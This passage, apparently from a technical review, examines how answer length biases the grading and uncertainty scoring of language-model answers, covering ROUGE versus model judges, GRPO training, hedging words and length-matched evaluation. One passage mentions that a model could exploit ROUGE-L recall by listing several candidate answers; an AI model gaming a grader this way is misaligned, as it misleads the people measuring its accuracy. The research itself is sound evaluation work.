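To measure the effect, Santilli and colleagues kept the answers and the uncertainty scores fixed and changed only the grader. They used four question-answering datasets, four models with about seven billion parameters each, eight uncertainty methods and seven graders, some at several thresholds. The graders included ROUGE and other word-overlap metrics, metrics that compare numerical representations of the answer and the reference answer, and model judges. The model judges were AlignScore, a small model trained to check factual consistency, and Qwen2.5-72B, a general language model prompted to compare the answer with the reference. They also tested token count and character count as length-only baselines.

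Four annotators each checked 450 answers from one of the models, 150 from each of three datasets. The table gives each grader's agreement with the individual annotators as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It also gives the rank correlation between an answer's length and the grader's verdict, where a negative value means longer answers tend to get worse verdicts.

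| Grader | Agreement with people | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.3 | 0.20–0.21 | −0.6 |
| ROUGE-L F1, threshold 0.5 | 0.00 | −0.5 |
| BERTScore, threshold 0.8 | 0.13–0.16 | −0.7 |
| ROUGE-L recall, threshold 1.0 | 0.71–0.75 | 0.0 |
| AlignScore, threshold 0.5 | 0.82–0.87 | −0.1 |
| Prompted model judge | 0.80–0.85 | 0.0 |
| Another person | 0.83–0.86 | |

The threshold of 0.5, which several earlier studies had used, produced no agreement with people. Much of this was due to the prompt, which called for "a single brief but complete sentence". A complete sentence is nearly always too long to pass when the reference is one or two words.

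Negative sequence probability had an absolute rank correlation of 0.9 with length. The length-only baselines were competitive with the uncertainty methods under the word-overlap and text-similarity graders but ranked last under the model judges. Santilli and colleagues think the same effect may have inflated the ranking of sequence probability in LM-Polygraph, an earlier benchmark.

The researchers also compared two probes, which are simple classifiers that predict correctness from the model's internal activations. The probes differed in their training labels. The one trained on ROUGE-L F1 labels had an absolute correlation of 0.7 with answer length, while the one trained on a model judge's labels had a correlation of 0.0. A detector can therefore learn to measure length from biased training labels, even if length is not one of its inputs.

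ROUGE-L recall avoids the length bias because it ignores extra words, but a model could exploit it by listing several candidate answers. The human labels have a similar limitation, because annotators were told not to use their own knowledge and to accept extra detail unless it introduced a contradiction. A grader that agrees with these annotators therefore recognises the right final answer, but may still miss other false content.

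### Detectors re-evaluated with a model judge

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues) makes a similar comparison for hallucination detectors, labeling answers with ROUGE-L F1 at a threshold of 0.3 and with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The researchers generated the answers with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on three datasets. Perplexity, which is based on the average log-probability per token, had the largest drop among the detectors. For Mistral on NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, its AUROC fell from 0.852 with ROUGE labels to 0.584 with the judge's labels.

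The paper reports this as a drop of 45.9%, but that figure is the difference divided by the lower value. Relative to the ROUGE result, the drop is 31.5%. Neither percentage is ideal, because chance performance on this measure is 0.5, not 0. Perplexity's advantage over chance fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of 76%.

The AUROC of answer length in tokens fell even more, from 0.934 with ROUGE labels, the highest of the nine measures in that setting, to 0.634 with the judge's labels. If the judge is right, the label-error formula shows that ROUGE errors unrelated to length could not have produced the 0.934. ROUGE labeled 7.8% of these answers correct and the judge labeled 39.0% correct, so by the judge's labels at least 34% of the answers that ROUGE rejected were correct. That makes $p-q$ at most 0.66, so if the errors were unrelated to length, even a perfect detector could not score above 0.83.

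The re-evaluation did not lower every result. On the trivia dataset TriviaQA, perplexity's detection score for Llama rose from 0.733 to 0.789 when the judge replaced ROUGE. The gap between the two graders also depended on the prompt. With no examples in the prompt, ROUGE accepted 24% of Llama's answers on NQ-Open and the judge accepted 43%. After the researchers added five examples with very short answers, the figures were 28% and 29%. The examples also reduced the difference between the graders in the average AUROC of eRank, a detector based on internal activations, from 0.127 to 0.029. Much of the disagreement between the graders therefore came from the format of the answers.

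The researchers also repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which lengthened the text without adding information. With ROUGE labels, AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 with no repetition to 0.964 with four repetitions.

To check the judge, three people labelled 200 of Mistral's answers. ROUGE and the judge each flagged 95.7% of the answers that people considered hallucinated. But people considered only 40% of the answers ROUGE flagged to be hallucinated, compared with 74% for the judge. These figures probably overstate how often both graders are wrong on ordinary answers, because the researchers chose the sample to include many cases where the two disagreed.

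Length remained useful with better labels. In the five-example setting, the average length of ten sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral across the three datasets, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.635 for perplexity. For Llama, average length reached 0.721, but perplexity and semantic entropy did better, at 0.784 and 0.773. Ielanskyi and colleagues likewise found answer length among the top three of 14 methods in 31% of their question-answering settings when they averaged over several judges. When they picked the grader most favorable to length, the figure was 56%.

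These results are hard to reconcile with Santilli and colleagues' experiments, in which length ranked last. The prompts may explain some of the difference, since asking for one brief sentence leaves less room for length to vary. Length can also be a real sign of error, in which case it should still help predict errors to some extent under a good grader.

### Translation quality estimators

Metrics trained specifically to judge quality show similar biases. A quality estimator scores a machine translation without a reference translation, and developers use such scores to filter training data and choose between candidate translations. In *Penalizing Length*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested six estimators on professional translations from English into ten languages. They treated these translations as error-free and joined up to five consecutive passages from the same document, so that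 the text grew longer without any drop in quality.

All six estimators gave the longer texts lower scores in every language. On a 100-point scale, the drop ranged from 1.5 to 13.5 points. A minor error counts for four points on that scale, so the largest drop equals more than three minor errors in text that should contain none. Zhang and colleagues argue that small flaws the translators missed could not explain drops of that size, even though longer text is more likely to contain them.

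The second experiment varied the wording but kept the content fixed. It used 1,759 pairs of translations of the same text, one shorter and one longer, which two professional annotators had independently rated as equally good. An unbiased estimator would score the shorter version higher half the time. Two estimators trained on human ratings, MetricX-24 and CometKiwi, scored it higher in 50% to 60% of pairs, depending on the direction of translation. Two small prompted models were close to 50%, and a larger one, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored the longer version higher in nearly 60% of pairs. An estimator can therefore be biased against text with more content and still be neutral towards wordiness, or even biased in favour of it.

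Zhang and colleagues trace the penalty in MetricX-24 to its training data, which contains few long examples without errors. Larger versions of the model were no less biased in the second experiment. Training the model to predict errors per unit of length, then multiplying the prediction by the length, reduced the penalty for texts of more than three passages. Giving the model a reference translation also reduced the bias but did not remove it.

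### The limits of model judges

For short factual answers, the evidence favours model judges over word overlap. In Santilli and colleagues' test, the judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, and their verdicts were almost uncorrelated with response length. The choice of judge also seems to matter little on most such datasets. In *The Illusion of Progress*, GPT-4o-mini and the larger GPT-4.1 agreed with kappas of 0.85 to 0.94 on the three main datasets. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the kappa was 0.71, and the researchers dropped that dataset.

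Judge models can favour the longer of two responses. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, human raters considered some pairs of responses tied. When a judge picked a winner in these pairs, it picked the longer response 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses by 11.3 points more than people did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them slightly less than people did.

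*The Illusion of Progress* also uses GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The model's preference for longer responses when choosing between two may not carry over to checking one answer against a reference. If it did, the judge would mark some long wrong answers as correct, and the benchmark would underestimate how well scores that rise with length detect wrong answers.

Judges are much less reliable without a reference answer. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, asked models to decide whether the final answers of 316 long reasoning responses, averaging about 3,000 tokens, were correct. With the reference answer, accuracy rose from 40% to 80% for GPT-4o-mini, from 71% to 82% for GPT-5.2 and from 60% to 89% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Even the most accurate judge mislabeled more than one response in ten. If a judge made more of these errors on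 long responses, rejecting correct answers would raise the measured performance of a score that treats longer responses as more likely to be wrong, while accepting incorrect answers would lower it.

Santilli and colleagues point out another risk, which arises when the same model judges the answers and computes the uncertainty score. A model that misreads an answer may be confident in it and mark it correct, which makes the score look better than it is. They recommend checking any judge against human labels before using it on a new task.

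A judge's verdict can also change with the prompt or from one run to the next. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that with a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's AUROC could reach 0.04, about as large as many of the differences between methods. They recommend computing the AUROC separately with each of several judges and averaging the results. Averaging over four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten brought little further improvement. Averaging cannot remove a bias that all the judges share, such as a preference for long answers. That preference would have little effect if only responses of similar length were compared.

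Ielanskyi and colleagues used two kinds of tasks that software can check exactly: programming problems with unit tests, and writing tasks with rules such as a required number of words. When they tried model judges on the writing tasks, most judges' grades ranked the uncertainty methods in an order unrelated to the one from exact checking. Only the largest judges, with a prompt adapted to the task, did better. The original prompt asked whether the response meant the same as a reference text, but a response can follow all the rules and mean something different.

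## Length and hedging in correct and incorrect responses

Wrong responses tend to be longer even when the grader ignores extra words or checks only a final answer, so grader bias cannot explain the whole link between length and error. The strength of the pattern varies a great deal between tasks.

### Verbosity compensation

Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) gave an early account of the pattern in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*. When a model was asked for a concise answer but gave one that could be shortened without losing information, they called this "verbosity compensation" and likened it to human hesitation. To make it easy to detect, they chose questions whose reference answers had at most three words and counted any response of more than three tokens as verbose. By this rule, an average of 29% of GPT-4o's responses were verbose, with rates from 15% to 50% across five datasets.

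The verbose responses fell into five types. Some repeated the question, and some were vague, such as "It is very large" in reply to a question about the size of a dataset. Others listed several candidate answers, added details or added formatting.

Zhang, Das and Zhang graded the responses by recall. Adding words to a response cannot lower its recall and may raise it by chance. Concise responses still had higher recall in 63 of the 70 combinations of model and dataset, with an average gap of 12 percentage points.

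The researchers also found that in uncertain responses, the probability for the first token was spread more evenly over the candidates, and the informative ones did not stand out. The model often began these responses with a safe phrase, such as a repetition of the question, and then had to keep writing to complete the sentence. This fits the doubt route from the first section. But the researchers compared answers to different questions, so harder questions could also have caused both the extra words and the errors.

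A smaller test used reasoning traces. The prompt limited each step to fewer than ten tokens, and a trace counted as verbose if any step broke this limit. Recall was 11 to 25 points lower for verbose traces. However, a trace with more steps has more chances to break the limit, so the verbose group probably contained many traces that just had more steps.

### Trace length as a confidence signal

Devic and colleagues tested whether the length of a reasoning trace could serve as an uncertainty score by itself. They used six reasoning models built on versions of Qwen2.5 and ten datasets of mostly factual, medical and general-knowledge questions. They compared length mainly with stated confidence, a phrase or number the model gives when the prompt asks for it. Averaged over datasets and prompts, the AUROC of trace length was within two or three points of that of stated confidence for every model.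 Length also worked about as well when the prompt did not ask for confidence.

The two scores overlap only partly. Among answers with the same stated confidence, longer traces were more often wrong. Devic and colleagues therefore combined the two by putting them on a common scale and adding them. If $L_i$ is the length of trace $i$ and $c_i$ its stated confidence, the combined uncertainty score is

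$$u_i = \frac{L_i-\bar L}{s_L} - \frac{c_i-\bar c}{s_c}$$

where $\bar L$ and $\bar c$ are the averages over the dataset and $s_L$ and $s_c$ the standard deviations. This requires a batch of responses but no correctness labels. For the four larger models, the sum was the best of the three scores in 110 of 120 combinations of model, prompt and dataset.

Length was much less useful for the base models than for the reasoning models built from them. Althoubi summarises the results as AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.79 for the reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for the base models. Devic and colleagues conclude that reasoning training creates the signal, and they tested two simpler explanations.

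**Question difficulty.** Length remained informative among mathematics problems of similar rated difficulty, as the first section described. But correct traces also grew steadily longer from the easiest level to the hardest, so length partly reflects difficulty. GPT-4o rated the problems, and one it rates as easy may be hard for the model being tested, so some of the signal within each level could still reflect difficulty.

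**Length bias in training.** Developers often train reasoning models with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each question, the model writes a group of responses, and each one receives a reward $r_i$, for example 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The advantage of a response compares its reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

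Training raises the probability of tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in responses with a negative one. GRPO weights each token by its response's advantage, $A_i$, divided by the number of tokens in the response. Suppose half the responses in a group are correct, so that correct responses have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones have −1. Each token then has a weight of −0.002 in a wrong 500-token response and −0.0005 in a wrong 2,000-token response. Per token, longer wrong responses therefore get a weaker penalty, and shorter correct ones get a stronger reward. This alone could teach a model to write more when it is wrong.

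A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by length. Devic and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems with each method and tested each resulting model on the ten datasets.

| Training | Trace length, average AUROC | Stated confidence, average AUROC | Trace length on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.558 | 0.618 | 0.538 |
| GRPO | 0.585 | 0.559 | 0.643 |
| Dr. GRPO | 0.591 | 0.569 | 0.683 |

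Length became slightly more informative with both methods, so the signal does not depend on the division by length. However, TriviaQA alone accounts for nearly half of the average gain under Dr. GRPO.

The division may still affect how long the longest wrong responses become. On TriviaQA, the model trained with GRPO averaged 2,846 characters when wrong and 795 when right, but the medians were 836 and 631. A minority of extremely long wrong responses must have produced most of the gap in the averages. With Dr. GRPO, the averages were 1,314 when wrong and 1,003 when right.

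### Forking tokens

Devic and colleagues favour an explanation based on forking tokens, which tend to appear where the model spreads its probability over many candidates and the text could easily have continued differently. To find them, the researchers averaged the entropy of the model's prediction over every occurrence of each token. Words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" ranked high. In two reasoning models, trace length had a median rank correlation above 0.8 with how often the 50 highest-entropy tokens occurred.

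For the model OpenThinker2-32B, the average AUROC over the ten datasets was 0.728 for trace length and 0.738 for the count of these 50 tokens. Sequence probability reached 0.744. Counting a single well-chosen word gave 0.724, and on seven of the datasets that word was "maybe". (The researchers picked the best word for each dataset by its AUROC, so this last figure is somewhat optimistic.)

Devic and colleagues conclude that trace length works as an uncertainty score because it tracks these signs of uncertainty, but the word counts could also be predictive only because they track length. They also found that the AUROC rose roughly steadily as they added more tokens to the count, until it matched trace length's. But any count becomes a less noisy measure of length as it includes more words.

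The number of forking tokens did slightly better than length on eight of the ten datasets, which favours Devic and colleagues. If these tokens occurred at the same rate in right and wrong traces, their count would only be a noisy measure of length and should do worse than length itself. The wrong traces therefore probably contained more of them than their length alone would predict, though the average advantage of 0.01 suggests that the extra information is small.

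A model can keep writing "wait" after it has settled on its final answer, so such words may not always express uncertainty about that answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) divides traces at the point where the model settles and compares the words that open sentences before and after it. Across three models, "wait" and "but" were among the most frequent markers on both sides, and no marker shifted consistently from one side to the other.

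### Where Althoubi disagrees

Althoubi tested eight models, four with reasoning and four without. The set includes two Qwen3 models that he ran with reasoning on and off, which kept the weights the same. On the competition problems in MATH-500, the AUROC of output length ranged from 0.838 to 0.929 across the eight models. It averaged 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without. Gemma-3-27B, which has had no reasoning training, had the highest value.

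He had predicted in writing that reasoning models would show the stronger link, and he reports that the prediction failed. Within the two Qwen3 pairs, length did work slightly better with reasoning on (0.868 against 0.838, and 0.865 against 0.854). But the same trained weights produce both kinds of response, so this comparison cannot show the effect of reasoning training. The evidence that the link does not require reasoning training therefore comes mainly from the two Gemma models.

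In both papers, longer responses are more often wrong, but the explanations differ. Devic and colleagues attribute the signal to reasoning training, while Althoubi attributes its strength to the task. In his data, the AUROC of length ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, where length varies widely and follows difficulty, and from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. He argues that because most of Devic and colleagues' datasets were multiple-choice, they saw a weak version of the signal and took reasoning training to be its source.

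This explains why Althoubi's figures are higher, but not everything in the other study. TriviaQA is not multiple-choice, yet trace length had an AUROC of 0.810 there for OpenThinker2, its best result. In the GRPO experiment, training raised the AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.538 to as much as 0.683 with the same questions and answer format. Reasoning training can apparently strengthen the signal on some tasks, although Gemma has a strong one without it.

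Multiple-choice questions also limit how well any score can do, because a lucky guess looks the same as an unlucky one. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $K$ of the questions and guesses on the rest, with a chance $c$ of being right. Its accuracy is $a = K + (1-K)c$, and Althoubi shows that the highest possible AUROC is

$$\frac{K}{a} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)c}{a}$$

Gemma-3-12B answered 38.6% of questions correctly on GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option science questions. By this calculation, it answered only 18% of the questions correctly without guessing, more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses, and no score could exceed 0.735. The limit matters much less for accurate models. It is 0.992 for Qwen3-32B with reasoning on the ten-option MMLU-Pro.

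Responses that hit the token limit raise the AUROC of length because they are the longest in the data and the grader marks them wrong if they stop before giving an answer. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B got 27.8% of its responses wrong on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, and 7.8% of its responses contained no answer. More than a quarter of its errors could therefore be detected by checking for a missing answer, without any uncertainty score. On MATH-500, fewer than 1% of responses contained no answer.

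Althoubi also compared MATH-500 with the four other benchmarks pooled, on which he had not fitted any of his scores. The AUROC of length was lower on the pooled benchmarks for all eight models, by 0.079 to 0.220. This drop was larger than that of any of three other scores for six models, and about the same as the largest of theirs for the other two. Raw length has no parameters to fit, so the drop comes from the benchmarks, two of which are multiple-choice. A developer who tests length only on competition mathematics will still overestimate how well it works elsewhere.

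### Tasks where length tells little

Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2025), in *Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains*, compared a moderately difficult benchmark with a very hard one. On Omni-MATH, where DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each got about 70% right, accuracy fell by 6.2 percentage points per thousand extra words for DeepSeek-R1 and by 3 for Claude. On Humanity's Last Exam, where both models got about 9% right, accuracy had no clear relation to length, since long and short traces were both usually wrong. Devic and colleagues likewise found that the AUROC of length fell on subsets where their models did badly.

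The signal can also disappear when models answer most questions correctly. Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, gave 169 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models, most of which got more than 70% right. Correct responses had a median of 280 tokens and incorrect ones 256. When the models also received a report with retrieved evidence, the medians were 660 and 668. For length as an uncertainty score, the paper's Cliff's delta values convert to AUROCs of 0.48 without the report and 0.50 with it.

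These figures pool models with very different accuracy. If the stronger models also tended to write more, pooling could hide a link between length and error within each model. But an operator who applied one length threshold to all 34 models would have gained nothing from it.

### Hedges in short answers

Hedges are rare when models answer briefly. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) asked five open models 142 factual questions, each once in full and once without a key detail. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They prompted the models for accurate and concise answers, and kept reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Two of the researchers judged whether each answer was correct and whether its wording was hedged, excluding replies that only asked for the missing detail.

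Hedges appeared in 24.7% of the wrong answers and 11.1% of the correct ones. For a binary signal like this, the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two rates, or 0.57. The study's three-level scale (hedged, qualified and assertive) had an AUROC of 0.56.

Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%. Withholding every hedged answer, about 17% of the total, would have lowered the error rate only from about 44% to 40%. Three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge, ranging from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. Removing the key detail made the models wrong more often, but they hedged their wrong answers at similar rates with and without it (22.3% and 27.3%).

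The raters' judgements about wording depended on how they read the rules. Their agreement on this scale was moderate at first (kappa = 0.50) and became perfect only after they reread the definitions and rescored the answers.

### Hedges in reasoning traces

Reasoning traces have the opposite problem, because expressions of doubt are common in them whether or not the answer is right. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o label 15,282 traces from 15 small models on six benchmarks. One of the labels, "uncertainty acknowledgment", was for traces that expressed doubt, ambiguity or confusion. Depending on the benchmark, GPT-4o applied it to 25% to 85% of responses from reasoning models and 4% to 28% of those from comparable models without reasoning training. Nyandwi and colleagues call this a three- to sevenfold increase.

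Longer traces partly explain why reasoning models express doubt more often. When the researchers sorted the text-only models' responses into five groups by word count, doubt was still more common in the reasoning models in every group except the shortest. Training had therefore changed the style of the responses as well as their length. In one model family, OLMo-3, the difference was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning. At that stage, 33.1% of the reasoning version's responses expressed doubt, compared with 1.0% of the other version's. A hedge threshold set for an ordinary model could flag a large share of a reasoning model's correct answers.

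Responses that expressed doubt were correct less often than those that didn't, by 14 percentage points for text models and 16 for models that also take images. They were also correct less often when the researchers compared responses of similar complexity. To control for difficulty more strictly than Devic and colleagues had, the researchers then generated eight traces for each of 250 MATH-500 problems and compared traces on the same problem. In the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, traces with doubt were correct about as often as traces without it (a difference of 0.6 points). In the version without reasoning, traces with doubt were correct less often, by 9.4 points. The same comparison on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with images, showed no clear difference for either version of the related model Qwen3-4B-VL (1.7 points with reasoning and 0.4 without).

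For these reasoning models, then, expressed doubt seems mostly to indicate that a problem is hard, and it doesn't help identify which attempts at that problem are wrong. It can still help decide which questions to pass to a person. The test covers only small models on two mathematics benchmarks, and a yes-or-no label for doubt cannot show whether a trace with ten expressions of doubt is worse than a trace with one.

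The study's strongest predictor, "confidence calibration", is less convincing. The label means that the expressed certainty matches the strength of the reasoning. Text-model responses with this label were correct 99.6% of the time, compared with 20.0% for those without it. But GPT-4o was given the correct answer before it assigned the label, so it may have rated confident reasoning as well founded partly because the answer was right.

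### Specific words and trained markers

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues measured hedging as the share of sentences with at least one hedge, which partly corrects for length. Models hedged more on the harder benchmark, with a median of about 20% on Humanity's Last Exam and 10% on Omni-MATH. Within each benchmark, hedging correlated weakly with accuracy. The correlations for DeepSeek-R1 were −0.24 on Omni-MATH and −0.10 on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with −0.14 and −0.04 for the other model.

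Individual words predicted correctness better than the general rate of hedging did. Averaged over both models and both benchmarks, responses whose traces contained "guess" had 67% of the usual accuracy, and those with "stuck" had 70%. A simple rule marked an answer as wrong if its trace contained any of the five worst words. Its correlation with actual correctness was 0.215 on Humanity's Last Exam and 0.305 on Omni-MATH, compared with 0.085 and 0.065 for a threshold on stated confidence. Length did not predict correctness on Humanity's Last Exam, so the 0.215 correlation there is good evidence that some words carry information that length does not.

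That information may be about the question. The list of 25 harmful words also includes "combination", "positions" and "four", which are typical of counting problems, and both models did worst on discrete mathematics in Omni-MATH. The researchers appear to have chosen the words from the same responses they used to score the rule, which would make its score higher than it would be on new responses.

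Training can also make markers of doubt more reliable. *It's All Training* (2026) describes small models whose training traces label individual claims as confident or uncertain. In the three larger models, a smaller share of facts was correct when uncertain markers outnumbered confident ones in the trace than when the reverse was true (0.41 versus 0.50, for example). The smallest model, with 56 million parameters, showed no difference.

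Length probably does not explain this result, because the comparison uses the balance between two kinds of marker, which does not automatically change as a text gets longer, and because the uncertain traces led to answers with fewer facts. The same words may therefore be informative in a model trained to use them consistently and nearly meaningless in another.

### Should length be removed from a score?

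Length is worth keeping as a signal for withholding wrong answers. It takes no extra computation or change to the prompt, and it added information to stated confidence in most of the settings that Devic and colleagues tested. It also remained informative after they controlled for rated difficulty and removed the length bias from training. Althoubi found that a hedge count can do no better than chance at separating correct from incorrect responses once length is removed. This does not show that hedges are meaningless if length and hedges are both signs of the same doubt.

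One reason to remove the effect of length is that length changes easily for reasons other than correctness. Sadi and colleagues asked 50 medical questions with and without an opening sentence about the user, such as "I'm a patient who was just prescribed this." Stating any identity made the answers about 45% longer than those given to an anonymous user. The researchers did not grade the answers, but there is little reason to expect the longer ones to be much less reliable, since the questions were the same. A fixed length threshold would still flag more of them as unreliable.

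Models with the same accuracy also differ in how much they write. In Althoubi's tests, Olmo-3-Think-7B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning both solved 95.8% of MATH-500 problems on the first attempt, but Olmo used an average of 6,105 tokens and Qwen used 4,376. Length is therefore more useful for ranking one model's responses to similar questions than for comparing responses across models or tasks.

Removing the effect of length also matters when researchers claim that a score detects something specific, such as faulty reasoning. Althoubi fitted a combined score to six signals, including length, hedge counts and agreement between samples. Hedge counts had a weight close to zero in seven of the eight models, while agreement had the largest weight in all eight. An operator who already has the other signals would therefore gain little from counting hedges.

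These positions are compatible if the system keeps length as a separate input and uses hedges only for what they add beyond length. How much they add is still unclear, because it depends on how length is corrected for. Subtracting what length predicts left the AUROC of Qwen3-8B's hedge count slightly below chance, as the first section described. In another of Althoubi's comparisons, dividing the count by length lowered the AUROC from 0.815 to 0.611, still above chance. For Gemma-3-12B, the subtraction lowered the hedge count's AUROC from 0.467 to 0.148, far below chance.

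A result that far below chance means that responses with fewer hedges than their length predicts were usually the wrong ones, not that the signal has disappeared. This could happen if most responses contained no hedges. The subtraction would then reverse the score's dependence on length, giving the longest of these responses the lowest uncertainty scores even though long responses were the most likely to be wrong.

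## Comparisons at equal length and experiments that change the length

Althoubi's subtraction can overcorrect because it changes the score using a fitted relation that may not suit the data. Researchers can instead leave the score unchanged and compare only responses of about the same length. Neither method shows why long responses are more often wrong. To learn that, researchers have to change the text and observe the effect.

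### Sorting responses into length bins

Braun and colleagues controlled for length in three steps:

1. For each model, dataset and random seed, sort the responses by token count and cut the list into ten bins of equal size.
2. Compute the AUROC within each bin.
3. Average the ten values, weighting each bin by the number of responses in it.

If bin $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $n$ responses and has an AUROC of $A_b$, the result is

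$$A_{\text{matched}} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,A_b$$

Suppose a model writes 1,000 responses of 200 words, 80% of them correct, and 1,000 of 400 words, 40% of them correct. The number of hedges in a response follows the earlier Poisson model, with an average of one per 100 words at both lengths. If every correct response is paired with every incorrect one, the incorrect response is longer in 50% of the pairs, and it has more hedges in 79% of these, counting ties as half. It is shorter in 8% of the pairs and has more hedges in 21% of these. The lengths are equal in the other 42%, and it has more hedges in 50% of these. The hedge count's AUROC over all pairs is therefore 0.62. The matched AUROC, which uses only pairs of equal length, is 0.5, or no better than chance.

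Matching discards 58% of the pairs in this example, and would discard 90% with ten bins and errors spread evenly over them. Gemma 4, one of the models that Braun and colleagues tested, got 89% of 1,000 questions right on the benchmark MMLU-Pro. With ten bins, that leaves an average of about 11 errors per bin, with probably fewer in the bins with the shortest responses. AUROC is undefined for a bin without errors. An AUROC of 0.65 computed from 11 incorrect and 89 correct responses has a standard error of about 0.09. Averaging ten such bins reduces this to about 0.03, which is still as large as many differences between methods.

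Length also varies within each bin, so some of its effect remains. The AUROC of length itself within the bins shows how much.

The unit used to measure length also matters. According to Braun and colleagues, a 2026 study by Li, Liu and Zhang grouped outputs into bins by word count. It examined mathematical reasoning in diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. A formula can have many tokens and few words, so word bins and token bins may group mathematical responses differently.

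Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?*, removed the length difference between correct and incorrect responses from the data. They tested six uncertainty methods and four models on IFEval, a benchmark that checks whether a response follows its instructions. Incorrect responses tended to be longer across the models, so IFEval could only measure how the methods perform when length is a clue to correctness. They then built a benchmark with two versions, Controlled and Realistic, and made the Controlled version neutral in length. Existing methods struggled on the new benchmark.

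Unlike binning, a length-neutral dataset keeps every pair of correct and incorrect responses. But a score's result on it doesn't show how well the score would work on the mix of lengths a model normally writes, so developers need to test on both.

### Uncertainty scores with and without length control

Braun and colleagues tested three open reasoning models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small) on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. The median incorrect response was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, depending on the benchmark. They excluded responses that hit the token limit or contained no readable answer, so such responses cannot explain the gap, whereas they could explain part of the gap in Althoubi's data. However, the ratios pool the three models, which write at different lengths, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the models.

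The researchers also introduced their own score, U-Lens, which is the product of two quantities. The first is the average token entropy over the trace. The second is how far the model's internal activations point towards doubt at the marker that ends the reasoning. To measure this, the researchers took published lists of words that express doubt, such as "ambiguous" and "dubious", and words that express certainty, and estimated which directions in the activations lead the model to write such words.

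This table gives average AUROCs over the three models and four benchmarks for seven of the thirteen scores they compared.

| Score | All responses | Responses of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| TokUR | 0.696 | 0.602 |
| Feature-Gaps | 0.688 | 0.633 |
| Maximum token entropy | 0.677 | 0.626 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| Average token entropy | 0.673 | 0.659 |
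| U-Lens | 0.711 | 0.692 |

Length ranked fourth of the thirteen without the control and last with it. It still scores 0.524 with the control because responses within each bin vary in length, so a score in the right-hand column must exceed 0.524, rather than 0.5, to show that it measures something other than length.

TokUR fell from second place to ninth. It makes small random changes to the model's weights and adds up the resulting uncertainty over all tokens, so longer responses get higher scores. The maximum entropy lost more than the average entropy (0.051 against 0.014), which fits the earlier calculation that a maximum grows with the number of tokens. Feature-Gaps, which learns from labelled responses, lost 0.055.

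Controlling for length can also raise a score's AUROC. For Magistral, the AUROC of average token entropy rose from 0.608 to 0.626, and that of U-Lens rose from 0.657 to 0.683. This is likely because long traces contain many predictable tokens, which lower the average. The long traces were also more often wrong, so in many pairs of different lengths, the average would have rated the incorrect trace as less uncertain than the correct one.

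Braun and colleagues also tested a simple word count, the number of distinct words from the doubt list that appear in a trace.

| Model | Doubt words, all responses | Doubt words, similar length | Length, similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 0.559 | 0.521 | 0.521 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.604 | 0.544 | 0.527 |
| Magistral | 0.634 | 0.586 | 0.523 |

The count lost between 36% and 64% of its lead over chance. For Gemma 4, it did no better within the bins than length itself, so there is no evidence that it measured anything other than length. For Magistral, a clear signal remained. The test provides little evidence about everyday hedges such as "maybe", because the list mostly contains rarer words like "inconclusive", and 77% of Gemma 4's traces contained none of them.

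Subtracting the number of certainty words from the number of doubt words made the count worse than chance, with AUROCs between 0.331 and 0.423. Length probably explains part of this. The certainty list has 348 words and the doubt list only 61, so extra text tends to add more certainty words than doubt words, and the longest traces get the lowest scores. Among responses of similar length, the AUROCs were closer to chance (0.416 to 0.493).

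A trained detector can also rely on length. A linear classifier trained on Gemma 4's activations for TriviaQA reached an AUROC of 0.711 on MMLU-Pro, but only 0.461 among responses of similar length. On TriviaQA itself, it reached 0.781 overall and 0.746 among responses of similar length. The classifier had therefore learned something beyond length, but apparently only the part related to length carried over to MMLU-Pro. These figures come from a single random seed.

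### Adding length to a regression

A regression can use all the responses at once and hold several things fixed. To test whether a score differs between correct and incorrect responses of the same length, researchers can fit

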